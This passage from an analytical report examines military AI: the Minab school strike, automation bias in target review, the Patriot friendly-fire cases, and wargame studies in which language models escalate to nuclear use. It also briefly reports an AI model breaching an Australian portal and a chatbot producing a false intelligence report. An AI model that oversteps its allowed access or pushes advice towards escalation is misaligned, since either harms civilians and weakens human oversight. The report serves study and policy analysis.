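No one on the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials told Bloomberg that the reasons included the staff cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews were never required, but they had become routine in recent years.

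By a rough calculation, the cuts could have reduced the number of targets that staff had time to check by 90%. If a basic check takes half an hour, a full team of ten could have checked all 1,000 targets on the list in five ten-hour days. One specialist could have checked only 100 in that time. But even a full team would have made no difference if commanders had still left it out of the process.

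Bloomberg says it is unclear whether the team's checks would have raised doubts about the site. If the specialists had relied on the same database and old images, they would have made the same mistake. But mapping the civilian surroundings of a military base normally means looking for schools, and this one was in plain view and had a website. They would probably have found it in current imagery or public sources.

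### Who has investigated

An initial military review had concluded by early March that the United States was probably responsible. Cooper then ordered a fuller investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside Centcom to lead it. The general submitted the findings in April. In September officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon still described the incident as under investigation.

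The general's position gave the inquiry some independence. But it was not fully independent oversight, because the command that carried out the strike also ordered the inquiry, received its findings and was still reviewing them in June. Outsiders can't judge how good the investigation was until the Pentagon publishes it.

A separate review by the Defense Intelligence Agency had not begun by early July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which summarises another CNN story. The military had checked within a week whether the missiles hit what they were aimed at. The next step after a notable strike is almost always a study of all the intelligence about it.

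CNN's sources gave two different reasons for the delay, and both could be true. One said that the study could not run at the same time as the independent investigation. Another said that the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when the same agency's assessment undercut President Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The agency's director lost his job afterwards.

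The delay may have done practical harm. Sources told CNN that Centcom had let only a few officers see material from the investigation's interviews, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used it. The database may still have contained other records as old as the one for Minab.

According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found in a September report "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was indiscriminate and therefore a war crime. The mission is not a court, and its standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's. The mission concluded that the United States went beyond negligence in failing to update its records and confirm that the building was a military target, because the attackers knew of a substantial risk of hitting something civilian.

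The mission had good evidence about the school, including satellite images, photographs and videos. It also interviewed 73 people, but many of them may have known nothing about Minab, because the report also covers Iran's killing of protesters. Its evidence about what American officers knew is probably weaker. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no answer, so it presumably had to rely on public reporting for much of this. The Pentagon declined to comment on the findings, and a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports.

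### Would better knowledge or checks have changed the outcome?

The two cases went wrong for different reasons.

| | Chinese ship | Minab school |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The chatbot reportedly misidentified the cargo | No public evidence of one |
| Bad data | Unknown; the intelligence about the manifest may have been accurate | The site's record was about ten years out of date |
| Missing checks | Nobody caught the error before the report went out | The 2019 note never reached the database, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site |
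| Command pressure | Analysts describe general pressure to work fast, but no specific order is known | Commanders reportedly approved targets with old records to save time |

A more accurate chatbot might have prevented the false report about the ship. At Minab, a more accurate model would have made little difference if it had only processed the old record faster. Better databases would have helped there, but they might not have prevented the false report.

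It is fairly clear that an earlier check would have changed what happened with the ship, because officials stopped the operation once they found the error. If the report had disclosed the chatbot's role and the lack of confirmation, they would probably have stopped it before aircraft took off. It is less clear that the analyst lacked expertise. The analyst may have known that chatbots make things up and skipped the check to save time. An analyst working without a chatbot could also have misread the manifest, though probably not as quickly.

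The correction most likely to have saved the school at Minab had nothing to do with AI. If someone had copied the 2019 note into the official database and followed it up, the building would probably not have been on the list. A civilian-harm review would probably also have helped if commanders had listened. They had ignored warnings about old records, but a warning that the building was a school would have been very different. No published account suggests that a commander knew it was a school and approved the strike anyway.

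Going to war without Maven might not have saved the school either. With slower tools, Centcom would probably have attacked fewer targets on the first day and had more time for each. But the IRGC's navy was high on its list, and the database described the school as one of the IRGC's facilities, so even a much shorter list might have included it.

Minab is therefore better evidence for the danger of missing checks in military decisions than for the danger of ignorance about AI. But if the unreleased inquiry shows that staff had time to look at recent images and did not because they wrongly believed Maven had already done so, then better knowledge of that one product's limits might have saved more than 150 lives.

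## Does human review catch the system's errors?

The Pentagon usually responds to worries about AI targeting by saying that a person makes the final decision. Hegseth told senators in the spring that "AI is not making lethal decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). The law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on using AI in the steps that lead up to them. A lot therefore depends on whether the person who approves a target would notice the software's mistakes.

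### What a reviewer needs

Suppose that targeting software marks a lorry in a village as a rocket launcher, and an officer has to approve or reject the strike. To catch the mistake, the officer needs:

- **Time** to look at something other than the recommendation.
- **Independent evidence.** An officer who sees only the blurred image that misled the software, with a red box already around the lorry, will probably see a launcher too.
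- **Knowledge of how the system fails.** An officer who knows that the software confuses lorries carrying pipes with launchers will look closely at the load.
- **Authority to refuse.** If every rejection means an argument with an impatient commander, the officer will reject fewer targets.

An officer who lacks these can still click "approve". Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

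Knowledge may be the hardest of the four to supply. Owen Daniels of Georgetown told Military Times that officers can judge a system properly only if testing and training have taught them its limits. But the Pentagon's January strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. That leaves little time to find out how a new model fails, and even less to teach the people who review its output.

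### Why two checks may be worth little more than one

As an illustration, suppose the software is wrong about 5 per cent of the targets it recommends. If an independent reviewer catches 80 per cent of these errors, the share of recommendations that are wrong and still get through is:

0.05 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.01, or 1 per cent

If the reviewer trusts the software and catches only 30 per cent of its errors, the share is:

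0.05 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.035, or 3.5 per cent

Out of 1,000 recommendations, 35 errors would go undetected. With no reviewer there would be 50, so the second check still helps. But a commander who assumes that the reviewer is independent would expect only 10 undetected errors.

More accurate software can lead to more undetected errors if reviewers become less vigilant. Suppose an upgrade halves the software's error rate to 2.5 per cent, but reviewers relax because they rarely see a mistake, and catch only 30 per cent of errors instead of 80. Undetected errors then rise from 1 per cent of recommendations to 1.75 per cent. The size of that drop in vigilance is an assumption, but there is evidence that vigilance does drop. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2016 research review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently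 accurate than when its accuracy varied.

How often reviewers catch errors also depends on the kind of error. A reviewer may be good at spotting a misread image but have almost no chance of spotting an out-of-date record, such as the one for the school at Minab, if they can only check it against the same database.

A high catch rate doesn't by itself make someone a good reviewer, because anyone who rejected every target would catch every error. In the example, a reviewer who wrongly rejected one in ten of the 950 correct recommendations would throw out 95. The tendency to reject good advice from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion, can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected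 the identification.

### What the experiments found

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people follow AI advice in a simple military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The Russian and Chinese samples represented only urban adults.

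The participants had to decide from features such as the shape of its wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and could not see all the features clearly. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was correct, and whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

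In an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, people who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The researchers combined participants' knowledge of AI, experience of using it and general familiarity with it into one score. At the lowest scores, the estimated chance that someone would change their answer after AI advice was 20 per cent. It rose to 25 per cent in the middle of the range and fell to 16 per cent at the top. If knowledge causes this pattern, a short introductory course could make officers too trusting, and only a longer one would make them careful. But the researchers measured what people already knew and did not teach them anything, so some other difference between the groups could explain the pattern.

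The percentages include people who rightly accepted correct advice, so they measure reliance rather than mistakes. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Anyone that unsure has good reason to take advice, even from an adviser who is often wrong. The results at the top of the scale also probably come from few people, since only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

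In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they looked separately at the easier rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong and participants could see enough to tell. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, they estimated that the cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 per cent.

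The cadets also paid more attention than the young members of the public to how well their adviser had been tested. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told it had been tested extensively, whereas the public group switched about equally often either way. A good reviewer should take testing into account, and the cadets' response suggests that telling officers about test results could be worthwhile.

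Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds. This figure probably overstates how much people distrusted the advice. It counts people who did not change their answer and, judging by the number of rounds in the analysis, appears to include those who had nothing to change because their first answer already agreed with the advice.

How far do results from the public carry over to officers? In 2023 Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in, because there was no reason to expect the people who do this job to perform differently. The cadets did perform differently, so surveys of the public probably exaggerate how often trained officers would follow bad advice. But the comparison has several weaknesses:

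- The public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and came from nine countries.
- Fewer than half of the cadets who received an invitation completed the survey, and those who did got a small bonus on their course grade.
- The cadets may have done better because of their training, or because West Point selects people who are good at such tasks.
- The experiment tested bad advice but not missing advice, as when software fails to flag a school and the reviewer takes its silence as reassurance.

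Even with a perfect comparison, a 12-minute survey would be very different from a night shift in a war. Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They recommend repeating it with non-commissioned officers and with mid- and late-career officers. The earlier military studies they cite are mainly about attitudes to AI, which may poorly predict whether someone would catch its mistakes under pressure.

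### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that can detect, classify and fire on incoming missiles and aircraft largely automatically. In a well-documented case from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* describes the first shootdown. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. In the other case, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. According to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, US Patriot units fired on 11 targets during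 the invasion, so almost one in five was friendly.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defence secretary, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that its operators "were trained to trust the system's software". This suited a heavy missile attack, when people would react too slowly. In Iraq, though, allied aircraft made 41,000 flights while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. With more than 4,000 allied flights for each enemy missile, even a very low rate of misclassification could lead Patriot to shoot down an allied aircraft.

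The crews had little of the time or independent evidence that a reviewer needs. In the Tornado's case, they had less than ten seconds to decide. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Tornado's identification equipment, which should have told the battery that the aircraft was friendly, had probably lost power, although it appeared to the aircrew to be working. The battery was operating in autonomous mode, and the Defense Science Board found that Patriot batteries in general had weak links to other sensors and could be "very much alone".

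The crews also did not know how the system could fail. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that this information had not reached their training or procedures. Their training relied heavily on rote drills, and some key posts went to inexperienced people. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) added that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of their skills in tracking other aircraft had deteriorated. Whatever authority the crews had to refuse, the organisation encouraged them to fire early and to trust the system "without question".

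Automation bias alone is too simple an explanation. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame for the loss of the Tornado. The Defense Science Board said there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed. It also judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles, since none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Requiring crews to wait for confirmation each time might have saved the Tornado but let a missile through.

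The board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more control over the system. It also wanted the military to repair its identification system and improve how air-defence units share information. According to Hawley, the board's fuller report called for training on confusing scenarios with surprises.

This proved difficult in practice. Hawley's team watched a unit prepare in 2005 and 2006 to test new Patriot software. The unit completed its training events, but its crews did not reach the required standard. During the test, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common. Although Patriot's software in 2003 was not a modern machine-learning system, its operators had much the same job as people who review AI-generated targets now, which was to supervise a system that was usually right and notice when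 it was wrong.

### How many minutes per target?

Reviewers of targets on land usually have more than ten seconds. The first day of the Iran war had roughly 1,000 targets, so one reviewer working around the clock would have had about 1.4 minutes for each. With 20 on duty at all times, each could have spent about 29 minutes per target. Twenty is a plausible number to try because Kahn and colleagues report that an Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000.

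| Targets in 24 hours | One reviewer | 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 342 | 4.2 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1.44 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 5.8 minutes |

The lowest figure is the daily average over the 38-day campaign, which War on the Rocks puts at 13,000 strikes. Several strikes can hit the same target, so there may have been fewer targets to review. The highest figure is Maven's claimed daily capacity.

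None of these figures is an estimate of how long anyone actually spent on a target. Staff prepare many targets before a war starts, which changes the calculation a great deal. Suppose planners had fully reviewed 900 of the 1,000 targets in advance, and checking each of these for recent changes took five minutes. The checks would use 4,500 of the 28,800 minutes that 20 reviewers have in a day, leaving about four hours for each of the 100 new targets. But if reviewers skipped the checks, the old targets would be more dangerous than the new ones, as the Minab strike suggests.

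Israel's military has used a system called Lavender in Gaza to help identify suspected combatants. Early reports made the widely repeated claim that human operators had only seconds to decide on each target it suggested. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they write that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. However, they make this point in a footnote that relies on one newspaper article, so it hardly settles the matter.

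The two explanations require different remedies. If reviewers had too little time, the military could add reviewers. But if commanders accepted, say, 80 per cent confidence that a man was a combatant, a reviewer could spend an hour on his file and still approve a strike with a one-in-five chance of killing the wrong person. Steven Feldstein, of the Carnegie Endowment, similarly said at the hearing that if commanders decide a certain level of civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within limits that people have set.

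### The argument over speed

Military leaders want faster targeting because the side that decides first has an advantage. Admiral Cooper of Centcom said in March that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*. AI can also save time by removing tedious work. Lyngaas reports that Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, said Maven had replaced a process in which people moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Saving time this way need not shorten human review, and a commander could use the extra time to review targets more carefully.

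Critics doubt that commanders will use it that way. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that the Pentagon's current approach was to "sprint as fast as we can with scissors". At the September hearing, Mysyshyn said that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and questioned whether someone supervising several systems could spot a bad recommendation in time. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International warned that this speed makes it hard to tell afterwards whether anyone really exercised judgment before a strike.

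The commission opened the hearing with a story from Iraq in 2004. Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader, saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. No targeting screen would have shown Ellison the man's panic, and he had the authority to act on what he saw. He had to decide very quickly, so the story doesn't show that slower decisions are generally better.

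None of the five witnesses was from the Pentagon, so the hearing was not balanced, but not all of them treated AI as the problem. Feldstein said it can help verify intelligence, detect changes in images and decide which incoming drones and missiles to stop first. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate should focus less on how autonomous a system is and more on how it fails and whether anyone can audit its decisions. He called for wider AI education in the armed forces, with special training for people who work on targeting.

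Neither side has the most important number, the share of errors that reviewers catch. Feldstein asked how much data the Pentagon was collecting on whether its thousands of strikes had hit the right targets. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in May that funding had ended for a platform that managed data on civilian harm. Reviews after each operation could show how many errors got past reviewers. To calculate the share they caught, the Pentagon would also have to record the targets that reviewers rejected and check later whether those rejections were correct.

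## Could AI advice make leaders more likely to escalate?

Escalation is an increase in the scale or violence of a conflict, such as a move from sanctions to air strikes or from conventional weapons to nuclear ones. It is not always a mistake, because a threat can deter an attack and giving way can invite one. The worry is that AI could lead a leader to escalate when better advice would have led to a safer choice. This could happen in three ways:

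- **A false warning.** Software reports an attack, or preparations for one, that isn't happening. The chatbot's report about the Chinese ship was a mistake of this kind.
- **Advice biased towards force.** An aide asks a model for options, and it recommends threats or strikes more often than the situation justifies.
- **Less time to think.** Faster analysis lets both sides act sooner, so each leader has more reason to fear waiting.

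AI advice is more likely to lead to escalation if the leader doesn't know how the model tends to behave. A president soon learns which general always recommends bombing and discounts his advice, but can't do that with a model whose tendencies nobody has measured. A leader who doesn't know how often a warning system is wrong can't judge whether to wait for confirmation. A leader who assumes the software has already ruled out innocent explanations may see no reason to take more time.

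### The first experiments

Most of the experiments concern biased advice. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran simulations in which eight copies of one language model each led a fictional country for 14 one-day turns. Each turn, a copy could send messages and choose up to three other actions from a list that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, which began with no conflict, an invasion or a cyberattack. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

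They sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave level *x* a score of 2ˣ − 4. A de-escalating action (level 1) scored −2, posturing 4, non-nuclear violence 28 and a nuclear attack 60. A country's escalation score for the day was the sum of its actions' scores.

All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. GPT-3.5's average score in the neutral scenario rose from 10.15 to 26.02. In some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted these jumps. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in the neutral scenario, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one in any scenario. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm launched them in about 7 per cent of its actions.

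The average escalation score is a poor measure of which model is safer. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 scored 9.78 without taking any violent action, while Llama 2 scored 4.44 even though it sometimes used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 took about three times as many actions, and its many small provocations raised its score.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how AI models and national-security experts responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. The 214 experts, in 48 teams, played the president's advisers. They first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played the same game 80 times, simulating a whole team's discussion each time.

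GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to use the new weapon for automated targeting. Among expert teams that had made de-escalating choices in the first round, 65 per cent made aggressive ones in the second, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4 and about 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. There were so few expert teams that the difference between them and GPT-4 could easily be due to chance.

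GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when it was given the president's priorities, even though they included avoiding escalation. This may be because the first priority was to protect American service members. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed, even when the researchers instructed the model to make them argue. Describing them all as pacifists or all as "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their recommendations. A leader who asked such a model for a debate between hawks and doves would have heard much the same advice from both sides.

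These results are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since replaced all of these models.

### What newer models do

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues to see whether users could limit escalation. They chose one small model, Mistral-7B, because it had little safety training and they expected it to escalate readily. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation before acting cut the model's average escalation score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks. Lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, cut the score by 48 per cent. Adding a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent.

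Escalation in these games therefore depends partly on how someone sets up the model. That is reassuring if the person knows that the model tends to escalate, but an aide who doesn't has no reason to add the 50 words. An aide who wanted bold options could presumably prompt the model to escalate more just as easily. The calmer advice was not necessarily better, since the experiment did not measure whether the countries achieved their other goals.

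In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested much newer models in a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced what they intended to do. They then chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and their choice did not have to match their announcement. Sometimes an "accident" made an action more severe than the model had chosen, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

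At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

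Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because accidents worsened actions that were already severe. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing.

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of those without a deadline and in all of those with one. These percentages come from only 14 appearances by the model, and the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Still, a model that seems cautious when tested without a deadline could give very different advice when told that time is running out.

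Payne's rules also rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. A model could infer this from earlier turns, so some of the aggression may have been a good strategy under unusual rules.

In the newest experiment, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for recommendations, which is closer to how a government might use them. The researchers work at CSIS and at Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision systems. They used 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country was asking and how threatening the situation sounded. They asked each model every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

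In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat. Nuclear use made up under 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude never recommended it.

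GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the contrast is hard to put down to the choice of model. Part of it comes from counting games instead of answers. If a model used nuclear weapons in 2 per cent of its turns, independently of one another, its chance of doing so at least once in an 11-turn game, the average length with a deadline, would be:

1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 0.20, or 20 per cent

GPT-5.2 did so in every such game. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules, the accidents and an opponent that kept escalating.

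The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found may matter more than the averages. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model sometimes recommended a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one. An aide who asks once and passes on the answer would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. Consistent advice is not necessarily cautious, though. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and recommended nuclear use most often.

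The country and the wording also changed the answers. Models recommended a nuclear option in 31 per cent of cases when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. This gap may reflect the two countries' different forces and policies rather than bias. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

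### From a game to a real decision

None of these experiments measured whether a leader who received a model's advice escalated more than one who didn't. Rivera and colleagues, Elbaum and Panter, and Payne all had the models play leaders. Lamparth and colleagues and Jensen and colleagues asked models for advice, but nobody had to act on it. A real president would also hear from generals, diplomats and allies, who might talk the president out of a bad idea. But automation bias could lead a president to give the model's advice more weight than it deserves, especially if staff present it as their own analysis.

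The fixed lists of moves also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues let models answer "none of the above" on a sample of questions, the models did so in 19 per cent of the escalation cases. Across all topics, the alternatives they proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Leaders in a crisis often do the same, so a test that forces a choice between a threat and doing nothing may make models look cruder than they are.

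Simulated leaders have no real cities to lose, which is a good reason not to treat Payne's results as a forecast. Rivera and colleagues point to earlier research in which heavily computerised wargames led to more nuclear use, perhaps because computers failed to account for the human cost of war. The lack of real stakes explains less of what Lamparth and colleagues found, because their human experts were also playing a game.

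A critic could therefore call the experiments too artificial to guide policy, but Elbaum and Panter write that the US government already uses language models for scenario planning and for suggesting courses of action. Those models may come with instructions and documents that make them more or less cautious than the versions researchers tested. The Pentagon's manual on operational testing does not cover generative AI, and no public evidence shows that anyone has measured how readily officials' systems recommend force.

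A better experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give several hundred officers the same crisis, let half of them consult the model their command actually uses, and compare the two groups' decisions. They would also need to vary how much the officers knew about the model, to test whether ignorance worsens any effect of its advice.

### How AI could prevent a war

AI could also make mistaken wars less likely. The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner they mistook for an attacking fighter, although their ship's combat system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing and sending a civilian code. Better use of that information could have saved lives. Language models can read far more reports than a human staff can, and one of those reports may show that a supposed attack is an exercise.

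Faster analysis can also help. Suppose a leader has 30 minutes to respond to a warning and analysts need 20 of them to check it. If software cuts the check to 5 minutes, the leader has 25 minutes to think instead of 10. This helps only if the leader uses the extra time and the opponent doesn't start acting faster too.

The evidence for this case is indirect. Lamparth and colleagues cite research in which people forecast more accurately with a model's help, and suggest that governments could use cheap simulated wargames to look for ways to avoid accidental escalation. Payne found that Claude predicted its opponents' moves fairly well in games without a deadline, with an average error of 85 points on a scale that ran up to 1,000. But in games with a deadline, it was sometimes badly wrong at the decisive moment. In one game, Claude was well ahead with one turn left and treated GPT-5.2's earlier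 restraint as a sign of weakness, but GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

Elbaum and Panter, who favour using AI models, warn that the models' speed and lack of emotion could be weaknesses in a crisis. Leaders sometimes need to imagine how frightened the other side is, or to slow down until people are calmer. No published study appears to show that AI advice has stopped a real conflict, though such a success would be hard to prove and governments might keep it secret.

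### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some commitment of this kind, according to Jensen and colleagues. The US–China statement was political and had no inspections or other means of checking it. It also covers only the decision itself, so a president could keep complete control of the arsenal and still act on a false warning or choose from a list of options a chatbot had drafted.

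The two countries went a little further after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi in September 2026. They agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to a White House fact sheet cited in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). But InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what the two sides would tell each other.

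Such a channel could help with false warnings. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into the network of a Chinese power station, Washington could use it to tell Beijing that the intrusion was not the start of an attack. In Payne's game, the opponent saw only the action and had to guess whether it was deliberate.

For this to work, the government first has to know what happened. OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover that its model had breached the Australian portal, and a crisis could be over by then. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear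 command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

Beijing would also have to believe the message, since a government planning an attack could claim an accident too. The channel would do little about biased advice or shorter deadlines, because a leader who follows a model's bad recommendation may never think of it as an incident.

On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the alert channel as still under development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The fact sheet had promised another round of talks by November, but it is unclear whether they took place.

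## What can legislatures, courts and suppliers check?

Legislatures could stop armed forces from misusing AI by withholding money, courts by striking down unlawful decisions, and suppliers by refusing to sell. But they first have to find out how the armed forces are using it, which is harder with military AI than with most things a government does.

### Two black boxes

Governments keep many national-security decisions secret, so outsiders can't see how officials made them. Deeks (2025), in *The Double Black Box*, argues that AI makes this problem worse, because even people who can see a decision may not be able to explain what the AI contributed to it. Suppose a senator with the right clearance reads the file on a strike and finds that software ranked the target third out of 900. The senator may not learn why the software ranked it so high, and the officer who approved the strike may not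 know either.

*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of the book, describes how this weakens the usual checks. Government lawyers struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not know why an AI weapon failed or whether it played a part in killing civilians. They also may not know that officials used AI to write an important intelligence report, so they can't tell which incidents to investigate. The false report about the Chinese ship, for example, was in the standard format, so a committee that received a copy would have had little reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved.

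Deeks wants Congress to pass a law that restricts high-risk uses of AI in national security, bans AI from nuclear command and control, and creates a joint committee on AI. The government would have to report on high-risk systems much as it now reports on covert operations. It would also have to notify Congress of certain decisions involving AI, as the War Powers Resolution requires when a president sends troops into hostilities. Deeks also suggests an expert oversight board and wants the military to explain publicly why it uses AI in its decisions.

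Patel thinks more reporting would help but points out that these reporting models depend on a distinct event to report. A president approves a covert operation on a particular day, whereas targeting software may run continuously. At Maven's claimed capacity of 5,000 targets a day, a duty to report every recommendation would produce about 1.8 million notices a year, which nobody would read. A single notice when the system enters service would be manageable, but it would come before the system had made any mistakes. Congress could ask for notice only when AI contributed to a serious error, but someone in the Pentagon would have to establish and admit AI's part in the error.

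Patel also doubts that members of Congress and their staff have the expertise to evaluate what they would receive. They may also have little interest in looking for faults because, as Deeks notes, both parties see AI as the key to competing with China.

Secrecy is probably the easier of the two problems to reduce. Congress has required the government to consider publishing important opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret to approve spying. Patel writes that the published opinions, though partly blacked out, have shown the public how some surveillance programmes work and whether agencies obeyed the rules. Congress could require something similar for military AI. Publication would not explain a model's reasoning, but overseers often don't need that explanation. A committee that knew a system mistook one lorry in 20 for a rocket launcher could ask useful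 questions without knowing what caused the errors.

### What Congress can do

Congress has strong powers over the Pentagon, but each has limits.

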